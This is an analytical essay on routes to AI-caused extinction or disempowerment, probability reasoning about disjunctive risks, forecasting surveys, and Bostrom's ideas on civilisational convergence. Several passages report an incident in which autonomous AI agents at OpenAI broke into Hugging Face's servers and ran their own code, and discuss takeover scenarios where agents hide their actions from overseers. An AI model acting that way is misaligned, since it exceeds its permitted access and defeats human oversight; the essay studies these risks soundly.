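A person who wants to do harm could use an AI that is not misaligned and does what its user asks, so making it more obedient would not help. The danger depends on how much more the person can do with AI than without it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that researchers can measure this only by comparing similar people with and without the AI, and that better answers to written questions do not show that anyone would succeed in a laboratory.

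The harm then spreads by whatever means the person chose, such as an engineered virus. The barriers that must fail include limits on access to the AI, checks on laboratories and their suppliers, and the public-health response. OpenAI warns in its technical report on the July incident that attackers may adopt groups of autonomous agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

A doomsday cult might aim for extinction, but a dictator would probably want living subjects and could permanently rule people who had lost all influence. It is debatable whether that would count as disempowering humanity, since a few humans would still have plenty of power. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how widely people must share influence for humanity to keep its influence.

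An organisation can cause a disaster without anyone in it intending harm. Sienicki and Sienicki draw on Charles Perrow's work on "normal accidents", in which small faults combine unexpectedly because the parts of a complex system depend closely on each other. The July incident began with ordinary faults, namely broken test questions and a software store that nobody had designed to keep its users apart. When developers, managers and operators share responsibility, each may assume that somebody else has checked. An accident has no aim and would be unlikely to kill everyone by itself. The greater danger is that it could let a misaligned AI escape or give a malicious user access to a dangerous tool.

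### Competition and war

Two AI companies might both prefer to test their systems for another six months, but each may release early if it expects the other to. Such competition usually causes harm by weakening other barriers, for example by shortening tests or widening access to a system that nobody fully understands. It does not always make things worse, because legal liability and customers who want reliable products can favour the more careful company.

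Armed forces face similar pressure to automate, since the side that reacts more slowly may lose. A faulty sensor reading or a misunderstood manoeuvre could then start a war without any AI deciding to start one. Automated systems on both sides might respond to each other before anyone had checked what happened, and leaders would have minutes to decide whether an attack was real. Preventing such a war depends on people being able to verify what is happening and refuse to proceed before an irreversible step.

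Even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so this route would need some further cause to lead to extinction. It could also contribute to disempowerment without any fighting. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military systems may shrink in steps so subtle that nobody notices until people have given up their authority.

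### Losing influence while everything works

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a process that can begin when an employer replaces a worker with an AI that does the job better or more cheaply. Millions of such decisions could together have dangerous effects on institutions, even if the AIs do exactly what their owners want.

People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers. In the United States, pay for work has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Any of these people can refuse to cooperate. This need has given even dictators a reason to look after people, and much of it disappears if AI does most of the work.

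Competition spreads the change, because a company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that does not, and states fear falling behind their rivals. Expectations also speed it up. If people think AI will soon do a job, fewer train for it, which makes employers more dependent on AI.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if governments tried to correct what markets do, for instance by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, they could make the political problem worse, because citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them. It compares this to "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, since Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, though it was already a democracy and kept taxing its citizens' work.

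In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people are comfortable or even rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy or because nobody maintains the supply chains they rely on. Extinction would also require that even small groups could no longer keep enough land to feed themselves.

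*How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses legal liability for AI agents, answers that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that elections may continue, but expects them to matter less once politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and once automated police can prevent any serious protest. The reply is strongest early on, while strikes are still disruptive and governments still need income tax. Voters could then make rules that keep certain decisions in human hands, if they see the need.

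*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous AI. Many people would still have jobs and titles during that stage, which could make their loss of influence hard to notice.

### One blow or many

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) divides the routes by how the harm develops. The decisive hypothesis is that superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

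In the accumulative route, many AI systems, none of them necessarily superintelligent, damage particular sectors before the harms combine. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack, from which a healthier society might have recovered, hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments that nobody trusts cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

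In Kasirzadeh's scenario institutions break down, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a world where they may work very well, with a growing economy and falling crime, while people lose their say in them. People often group the two accounts because both describe slow change, but a government that watched for blackouts and market crashes could miss the second process entirely.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. The criticism is fair because mass unemployment or a financial crash could provoke a backlash or cut off investment long before either process was complete.

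Kasirzadeh and Sotala also disagree about which features belong together. Kasirzadeh's decisive route combines a single superintelligence, rapid spread and an abrupt end. Sotala treats the number of AIs, their abilities, how they gain freedom and the size of their advantage as separate questions, so any mixture is possible. Cotra's scenario supports Sotala's approach, because it starts with many agents and develops slowly inside a company, yet ends in a takeover.

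### From severe harm to extinction

Civilisations have collapsed before without humans dying out. Kasirzadeh argues that an AI disaster would be different because the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This supports the claim that a collapse would be fast and global, but it does not show that the collapse would be permanent, still less that it would kill the last survivors.

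Sienicki and Sienicki stress that extinction needs some further mechanism to reach those survivors. If so, accidents, wars and accumulated breakdowns are weak candidates, because none of them inherently involves seeking out the people who remain. The stronger candidates are an AI that has taken control and aims to eliminate humanity, a human with the same aim and sufficiently powerful tools, and a form of absolute disempowerment that removes what people need to live. The objection doesn't apply to disempowerment itself, which could happen without any deaths.

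### Whether institutions can adapt in time

Aviation, medicine and nuclear energy were all dangerous, and all of them developed standards, regulators and professional habits that made them safer. If AI spreads through the economy slowly, institutions might manage it in the same way. Sienicki and Sienicki take this seriously as a reason for caution about predictions of catastrophe. Their reply is that institutions can improve and still fall behind. They write the gap as

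$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

where the first term is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and the second is people's capacity to understand, limit and stop them. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens. A widening gap may still be safe if there was plenty of margin to begin with, and a steady one may be dangerous if there was none. Nobody has a common unit for the two quantities, so the equation cannot tell us which case we are in. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring narrower things, such as how often monitors detect a specified dangerous behaviour while there is still time to act.

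Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and the industry survived to use what they learned. The July incident has started a similar process. OpenAI has listed its lessons, including that security controls must be independent of one another, and The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and let outsiders help investigate the worst. People can learn this way only from failures they notice and survive. Cotra doubts there will be another warning as clear, because later agents may hide their actions better and companies could cover up what they find.

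Slow adoption would help most with accumulated damage and gradual disempowerment, where the harm grows with the number of jobs and services that people hand over to AI. It would give people more time to write rules, but it would not remove the incentive to replace workers and other people with AI. It would help much less against a takeover that began inside an AI company, which uses the newest models before anyone else has them. The agents at OpenAI went from the first message on their main board to running their own code on Hugging Face's servers in less than three days.

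## Do many paths make extinction more likely?

Nuclear war, engineered pathogens, deliberate heating and several kinds of AI failure could all threaten humanity. Having many possible paths makes extinction likely only if those paths have substantial probabilities of their own and don't largely overlap.

An argument is disjunctive if any one of several events would be enough to produce the outcome, and conjunctive if every event has to happen. A burglar who can choose among five doors needs only one unlocked, while a burglar who must pass through five doors in a row needs all of them unlocked. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that a disaster with several sufficient causes is at least as likely as the most likely of them, and a disaster that needs several conditions is no more likely than the least likely of them. Extinction combines the two, because any of several paths could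 lead to it, but every step on a path has to happen.

### Five paths at 2% each

Suppose that each of five paths has a 2% chance of causing extinction this century (the numbers are invented). If the paths are independent, humanity survives only by avoiding all five, and the chance of extinction is

$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%$$

This is a little under 10% because adding the five figures would double-count futures in which more than one path would have been fatal. Closing one path lowers the total to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%.

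If the five paths always happen together, the total risk of extinction is only 2%. Closing one of them wouldn't lower it, since the other four would still kill everyone.

Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a war between great powers, and that none of the paths can happen without one. If war comes, each path has an independent 10% chance. Each path still has a 2% chance overall (0.2 × 0.1), but the total is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.9⁵), or 8.2%. If the shared cause is rarer and deadlier, the total falls further:

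| How the five 2% paths are related | Chance of extinction | After closing one path |
|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 10% | 8% |
| They are independent | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| A shared cause has a 20% chance, and each path then has a 10% chance | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| A shared cause has a 4% chance, and each path then has a 50% chance | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| They always happen together | 2% | 2% |

Where there is a shared cause, making it half as likely would halve the total, which is far better than closing any single path.

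Shared causes appear to lower the total risk in the table because it holds each path at 2%. But someone who estimates each path separately may overlook that one disaster can make another deadlier, as when a nuclear war destroys the hospitals that would have contained a pandemic. Correcting that mistake raises the individual figures and may raise the total.

Making one path less likely can also make another more likely. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting access to the most advanced AI models, which makes misuse harder but could help a small group concentrate power. The remedy for concentrated power may be to distribute AI more widely.

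### Why a longer list adds nothing by itself

A forecaster who gives engineered pathogens a 2% chance of causing extinction might split them into terrorism, state weapons, laboratory accidents and attacks by AI. The four chances should still add up to about 2%. If the forecaster gives each one 1%, the total nearly doubles even though nobody has discovered a new danger.

Adding a path to the list should raise the estimated total risk of extinction only if the earlier estimate left that path out. For example, naming another natural hazard whose risk is steady over time doesn't raise Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper bounds on the risk of natural extinction, because those bounds already cover it.

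*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how small overestimates add up over a long list of paths. If 20 independent paths each have a 0.5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 9.5%. Someone who rates each at 2%, which doesn't sound alarmist, will get 33%. People rarely do this calculation explicitly. More often they just call the case for a risk "disjunctive" and leave the overestimate implicit.

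Double counting is especially easy with AI. If an AI killed everyone with an engineered virus, someone listing risks carelessly would count the event under both AI and pathogens. The same problem arises within AI risk. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala describes four ways an AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity: it could exploit a surplus of computing hardware, design ever faster machines, design ever smarter successors, or gradually take over work that people hand to it. He concludes that blocking one of them is not enough, but he also stresses that they can combine. For example, an AI that had gained power gradually might later find a way to make itself much smarter. His list therefore supports building several kinds of defence, but adding the four probabilities would count some scenarios more than once.

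### Six steps at 80% each

Conjunctive arguments have the opposite effect. If a disaster needs six steps and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 50% each, it would be about 1.6%.

This multiplication is valid only if each figure is conditional, meaning that it gives the chance of a step on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened. For three steps,

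$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

If the six 80% figures are not conditional, the probability that all six steps occur could be anything from 0 to 80%. It would be 80% if the steps always occurred together, and 0 if at least one step failed in every case.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, thinks people usually go wrong when they estimate an outcome's probability by multiplying the chances of its stages. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he discusses an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. After Trump passed the first four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets gave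 him 74%.

Yudkowsky identifies three errors that tend to make such totals too low. First, people don't revise their views enough when they imagine the early stages have succeeded. A candidate who wins four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, which makes winning the fifth more likely. Second, people overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, they prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

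Yudkowsky had cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work as an egregious example. Kaufman replied that his figures were already conditional and that he had left out other routes because one was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see more cases of people using the method before anyone called it a fallacy, which is reasonable, since a single surprising election can't discredit a method. Yudkowsky's complaint is about the numbers people put into the formula, which is itself a theorem.

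### Carlsmith's estimate and Soares's reply

The best-known calculation of this kind for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith assigns probabilities to six premises about AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or military strategy. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave his own probabilities for the same premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

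| Premise (each assumes the ones before it, and all refer to the period up to 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some of them seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 95% |
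| This grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 95% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 69%** |

Carlsmith's 5% is an estimate of disempowerment rather than extinction, and disempowered humans might survive. He calls his numbers unstable, and using low and high values for the premises gives totals from about 1% to 40%. He first published the report in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to above 10%. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, used his own figures in the argument and got 3%, which he then raised to about 4%.

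The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. Setting both to 100% and leaving the others alone would raise Carlsmith's original total from 5% to almost 10%. But the other probabilities might change too. If such systems arrive decades before 2070, people will have had less time to learn how to control them, which could make the third premise more likely.

Soares also objects to the argument's multi-step form. He argues that people trying to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, so the total for n steps will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ, or about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. He notes that Carlsmith's 5% is between these figures, and suspects that the format accounts for much of it.

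Carlsmith had also tried a three-step version, which again gave about 5%, though he admits that he was used to his earlier numbers by then. In his reply to Soares, he argues that some claims really do require many separate things to happen. For example, multiplying probabilities is the right way to estimate the chance of winning the lottery, being struck by lightning and being eaten by a shark on the same day. A good breakdown has as many separate requirements as the claim does, and states any factor that links them as its own premise.

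Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argues that several things must go right to avoid ruin: at least one leading organisation needs a workable plan and enough time, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisation must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. He puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90%.

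Reversing the argument in this way greatly changes the estimated risk. If ruin takes six steps, each 80% likely, the chance of ruin is 26%. If survival has six requirements, each 80% likely to be met, the chance of survival is 26%, so the chance of ruin is 74%. In Carlsmith's argument, humanity is fine by default, unless every premise holds, whereas in Soares's it is lost by default, unless every requirement is met.

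Carlsmith acknowledges that catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, so he treats his 5% estimate as a lower bound. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* adds that the report is framed more around avoiding catastrophe than around reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A world that hadn't built these AI systems by 2070 would count as a success in Carlsmith's calculation, although the danger might only have been postponed.

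Soares's list has the corresponding weakness. He had earlier offered Carlsmith a short version in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. His illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that humanity would surely have some chance even if one of the three were missing. Soares accepts that his longer list isn't "totally disjunctive", because a very good technical solution could, for example, make up for poor coordination. He also accepts that the requirements are correlated. If humanity is much more competent than he thinks, it would probably meet many of them at once, so adding problems to the list can't push the chance of survival towards zero.

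A commenter on Soares's post, titotal, pointed out that the post assumes an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had edited the post, replied that human intelligence is a weak standard to beat. He cited AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human thinking about Go after about 72 hours of self-play. But Go has fixed rules and needs no physical resources. An AI fighting humanity would have to contend with laboratories, power supplies and armed opponents, so the probability that it would win should be estimated separately.

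The choice of format seems to matter less than this dispute suggests. Soares got 77% from Carlsmith's three-step version and 69% from the six-step one, a difference of 8 points, while he and Carlsmith differ by 64 points on the same six steps. Soares could reply that the format had already pulled Carlsmith's individual numbers towards the middle, and that is hard to rule out. But they also disagree about specifics, including how soon the systems will arrive and whether a trillion-dollar disaster would make governments act. On the question of governments, Soares points to the poor response to Covid-19, and Carlsmith to the strong public reaction against nuclear power after much smaller accidents.

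### The forecasting tournament of 2022

Another approach is to ask many people and reward them for accuracy. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, according to Williams. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, in which participants had incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that improved others' forecasts.

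A "catastrophe" in the tournament meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant the population falling below 5,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

The superforecasters' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe were 4% from nuclear weapons, 2.13% from AI, 1% from natural pathogens, 0.8% from engineered pathogens and 0.05% from other hazards that humans don't cause. These add up to about 8%, close to their 9% estimate for all causes together, so they seem to have avoided serious double counting, though medians need not add up exactly. AI experts' median estimate for AI was 12%, more than five times the superforecasters' figure.

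The organisers had hoped that discussion would help the groups agree. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill should have let them converge on good predictions, but they didn't. In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Months of structured discussion still produced little convergence, according to *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026).

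Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down guests' arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that guests who disagree about existential risk differ mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and much less in their values or their view of present facts. Across all topics, only 6.1% of the 1,943 conclusions rested on more than one line of argument. In the pair they examine in most detail, the optimist Yann LeCun reaches his conclusion by three parallel routes, while the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy relies on a single nested argument. So disjunctive reasoning is not limited to people who expect catastrophe.

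By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's short-term questions. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters and the experts had performed about equally well overall. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. That is a reason to give the superforecasters' low figure for AI less weight, but it doesn't show that the experts' 12% is right, because someone can predict test scores well and still be wrong about whether capable AI would kill people.

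### Surveys since the tournament

The institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them about catastrophes of the size that the tournament had used. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe under two scenarios:

| By the end of | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
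|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Someone who thought the two equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would put the chance by 2100 at 6%.

The rapid column now deserves more weight than the experts would probably have given it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from April and May, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrived this century at all. The definition of AGI was demanding, but the November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues put comparable AI much sooner. The panel's views had also moved slowly, with the experts' average rating of how much AI will matter by 2040 rising only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point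 scale in nine months.

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. Panellists disagreed about which risks belong in AI's share. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. If the first group is right, adding a separate estimate for pandemics or war to the one for AI would count much of the same risk twice.

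Other surveys have produced a much wider range of answers, partly because they asked different people. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A February 2026 survey of 59 attendees, taken before a summit for people who work on existential risk, found a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 50.5% among the audience at a Harvard event, who answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. People who choose to attend an event about AI risk are likely to be unusually worried about it.

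Wording made less difference in the AI Impacts survey. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three of the survey's four versions of the question gave a median of 5% and the other gave 10%. Harvard's organisers changed the question more, adding a condition that AI development would be "unimpeded" and offering ranges to choose from.

The choice of which outcomes to count can matter even more. A total that combines extinction with disempowerment can't show how likely either is. One of the summit attendees put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment was a significant possibility. The institute's questions have the opposite limitation, because a world where everyone lives comfortably but has lost all influence would not count as a catastrophe.

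These surveys are good evidence that many informed people take the risk seriously and disagree enormously about its size, but they are much weaker evidence of the risk itself. There are no comparable cases to count, so a median of 5% isn't an observed rate of disaster. Respondents also read the same arguments and talk to one another, which makes a thousand similar answers far weaker evidence than a thousand independent measurements.

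We can still check forecasts of smaller disasters against what happens. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. It would also provide evidence on whether a serious warning would make governments act, which Carlsmith and Soares disagree about.

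## Would all advanced civilisations end up in the same state?

Estimates of extinction risk do not cover what happens to the civilisations that survive. They might all eventually become alike, whatever their history, or an early accident of politics or religion might permanently shape each of them. In 1997 Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, described these possibilities and sketched an argument that civilisations can end up in only a few states.

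### Convergence, divergence and tracks

Bostrom (1997), in the mailing-list post *Attractors and Values*, treats each possible civilisation as a path through a space of configurations. The convergence thesis is then that these paths draw closer together over time. He points out that this is too vague until we specify which civilisations it covers. One version covers every civilisation that the laws of physics allow. A narrower one covers only those that match everything we know about ours, which makes it a claim about humanity's own fate. A third covers every civilisation we could turn ours into, and if that version is true, we have no power over the long run.

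Even "we" needs defining. All living humans together could create a society without crime tomorrow, but you and I could not.

A rival view, the divergent track hypothesis, is that possible futures divide into a few clusters, and that civilisations within a cluster head for the same goal. The broader track hypothesis allows for either one track or a few. A track is a course that a civilisation is unlikely to leave once on it, unless something major intervenes from outside. The track hypothesis would be false if there were a huge number of possible destinations, or if societies never settled at all.

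Bostrom illustrates this with a story he calls somewhat ludicrous, in which every civilisation like ours produces either religion A or religion B, with roughly equal probability. Whichever appears makes its followers so zealous, united and adaptable that they take over their culture. They use drugs and implanted electrodes to keep believers and win converts, get better at this as they grow, and end up ruling the Earth. Then they turn as much of the universe as they can into whatever they value most, perhaps giant centrifuges that spin trillions of inscriptions in praise of A or B.

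This story has two attractors, so the convergence thesis is false in it and the track hypothesis is true. Knowing only that a civilisation resembled ours would give someone at best a 50% chance of guessing its end-state, but knowing which religion had appeared would let them predict the next billion years. However, the two universes differ mainly in the name on the centrifuges, so someone who belonged to neither religion might well count them as the same end-state.

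### The argument from desires

Bostrom offers only fragments of an argument for the track hypothesis and says that a full version would probably take a book. It has five steps:

1. Progress gives people and other agents more power, and a better understanding of what will happen when they use it, so the world comes to fit their desires more closely.
2. Progress also lets them change their desires to fit their higher-order desires, which are desires about what to desire.
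3. Large numbers of influential agents genuinely hold only a few highest-level desires.
4. There are therefore only a few attractors.
5. If civilisations approach each attractor in much the same way from any realistic starting point, those approaches are tracks.

A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes has a higher-order desire, which her craving usually overrides. If a pill could remove the craving, she would get her wish. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom 1997), a longer paper that includes a revised version of the post, suggests that the ability to choose our desires could make the distant future easier to predict. A forecaster might mainly need to know the limits set by physics and the higher-order desires of whoever has the most power when people first gain that ability.

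He then lists six candidates for a civilisation's basic values, "out of the hat": the greatest total pleasure, the average of what present-day humans want to want, the deepest or purest conscious experience, the most reproduction, the most practical usefulness (such as safety or computing power), and annihilation. Golf isn't on the list because people presumably play it for fun, and would give it up if they could get more fun by stimulating their brains directly.

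Annihilation can be voluntary or involuntary. Bostrom notes that involuntary annihilation isn't a value, but still counts it as a plausible track. We therefore can't use the argument from desires to list every possible end, because a civilisation might be heading for one that nobody in it wants.

Bostrom endorsed none of these claims. He wanted to show how someone might begin to theorise about such questions, so the argument's gaps don't reflect badly on him, but they matter to anyone who wants to rely on it.

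The first step is doubtful if nobody controls how a civilisation uses its power. Two countries that both want peace may still spend their growing wealth on weapons, an outcome neither wants. The economist Robin Hanson goes further in *The Great Filter* (1998), arguing that selection may shape the future whatever anyone wants. Crabgrass spreads without any purpose. Creatures whose purposes lead them to reproduce most come to dominate, and control over their own genes would only speed up the variation on which selection acts. Hanson thinks a civilisation trying to escape this process would need at least a strong world government that regulated childbearing, local economic growth and even the spread of ideas.

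If he is right, the argument fails, but its conclusion might still be true. Selection could drive many different societies towards maximal reproduction, the fourth value on the list, without anyone choosing it.

As for the second step, a person can have several higher-order desires that conflict, and being able to edit them doesn't determine which should win. Lower-order desires can also change higher-order ones. For example, someone who comes to love gambling may stop wishing that she didn't. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) doubts that even a very advanced agent could make its own aims coherent, and expects struggle to continue among whatever new kinds of life appear.

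Bostrom describes a superintelligence that engineers reward with pleasure for solving a physics problem. If it can rewire itself, it will switch on the pleasure and ignore the problem. He concludes that such a system would need a goal in the outside world, perhaps with a rule against tampering with its own motives. This rules out some candidates for a stable civilisation, such as one in which each powerful agent seeks only its own pleasure, but leaves a vast number of external goals.

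The third step seems the weakest. Even if there were only a few basic values, agents could mix them. A civilisation could divide its resources among the five values other than annihilation in 1,001 ways, even if it did so only in steps of 10%. Some of the values also lead to different results in different places. Two civilisations that both followed the average of their members' higher-order desires would end up alike only if their members had wanted similar things to begin with.

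A few months after the original post, Bostrom (1997) wrote in *Re: After the Singularity* that one could argue that the higher-order desires of the influential people in the society that builds the first superintelligence would determine all later development in a growing sphere around the Earth. That would set humanity's course, but it is a poor argument for convergence, because a different society might have built superintelligence first and wanted something else.

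### Hanson asks for a process

The previous year, on the same mailing list, Hanson had debated Dan Clemmensen, a member who proposed that advanced civilisations might all stay in their home star systems. In Clemmensen's scenario, each star system is taken over by a single superintelligence, and all of these superintelligences independently reach the same "super-logical conclusion" that travel to other stars is uneconomical.

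Hanson (1996), in *Re: Darwinian Extropy*, replied that whether something is economical depends on somebody's preferences. The scenario therefore needs a process that makes every superintelligence place almost no weight on distant returns. Evolutionary selection can make preferences converge, but it seems to favour the opposite preference, since those who invest in the distant future end up with more descendants. Having only one mind per star system doesn't help the scenario much, because one mind can act on a weighted average of many preferences, as people do.

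Two days later Hanson added that one should expect diversity, at least across the whole visible universe, unless some process pushes civilisations towards conformity. Clemmensen had defended his scenario by saying he claimed only that it was plausible. Hanson answered that an unknown process might exist, but that this only made the conclusion possible. If that were enough to make it plausible, he argued, then everything short of a contradiction would be plausible.

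Clemmensen then suggested that a superintelligence might think so fast that any return from another star would come too far in its subjective future to justify sending a probe instead of turning the probe's mass into computing hardware. Hanson saw no reason why a mind's hardware should determine how much it discounts the future. Suppose a mind runs a million times faster than ours, so that a 200-year round trip feels like 200 million years. At that speed, the probe is worthless if the mind cares 1% less about each successive year of experience, but may be well worth sending if it cares about all years equally.

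Anyone who defends the convergence thesis still has to identify a process that would cause convergence, as Hanson demands. Selection is one candidate, but it works only on some traits. In his 1998 paper, Hanson expects settlers separated by light years to differ greatly in culture, language and bodily form, but much less in choices that would put a society at a competitive disadvantage.

Civilisations might also end up in the same state because they reason their way to the same beliefs. Bostrom suggests that if there is a correct theory of consciousness and it can be discovered, most intelligent civilisations will probably come to believe it. Their beliefs about consciousness would affect whether they replaced themselves with machines. But two civilisations could agree that computers can be conscious and still disagree about whether to hand the world over to them. Shared beliefs would lead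 to similar behaviour only if the civilisations already had similar goals, and whether superintelligent minds would share goals is a separate dispute.

### The wise singleton

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes extinction and extremely high capability as the two attractors for a hypothetical wise singleton. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, "wise" here means patient and alert to existential risks.

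The singleton soon dies out if its capability is too low, for example because its population is tiny. If its capability is somewhat higher, its fate depends on luck. Above a certain level, which Bostrom calls the wise-singleton sustainability threshold, it will almost certainly keep growing until it can use much of the accessible universe. The toy equation with a threshold between 0 and 1 follows the same general pattern. *Superintelligence 8* reports that Bostrom's threshold appears to be low, and that a wise singleton with merely human intelligence would already be above it, but humanity lacks the necessary wisdom and unity.

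The reachable universe could support at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations, enough to simulate about 10⁵⁸ human lives.

But this picture, like the toy equation, describes capability without specifying values. Religions A and B could both become wise singletons, cross the same threshold, launch the same probes and collect the same starlight, and still fill the universe with different things. Nearly any large ambition gives a civilisation a reason to gather energy and matter, so it is much easier to argue that civilisations will converge in capability than in what they do with it.

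One member of the reading group objected that a civilisation might choose a third option and settle into a self-sustaining society that doesn't expand. Another replied that thinking uses up free energy, so no society can sustain itself for ever on a fixed supply, and that aliens might take the resources it left alone and could later threaten it. A singleton with modest aims might accept these disadvantages. A society that lived around one star for a few billion years would have lasted long enough to count as an end-state, even if its energy eventually ran out.

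### The Great Filter

If advanced civilisations tend towards very high capability, some should have reached it before us. Between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s, the physicists Michael Hart and Frank Tipler argued that aliens with self-replicating probes would have reached Earth long ago, and that since they haven't, they don't exist (Williams 2026, *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life*). *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) puts the time needed to spread through the galaxy at 1 to 100 million years, far less than the age of the galaxy's thin disc, which is about 10 billion years.

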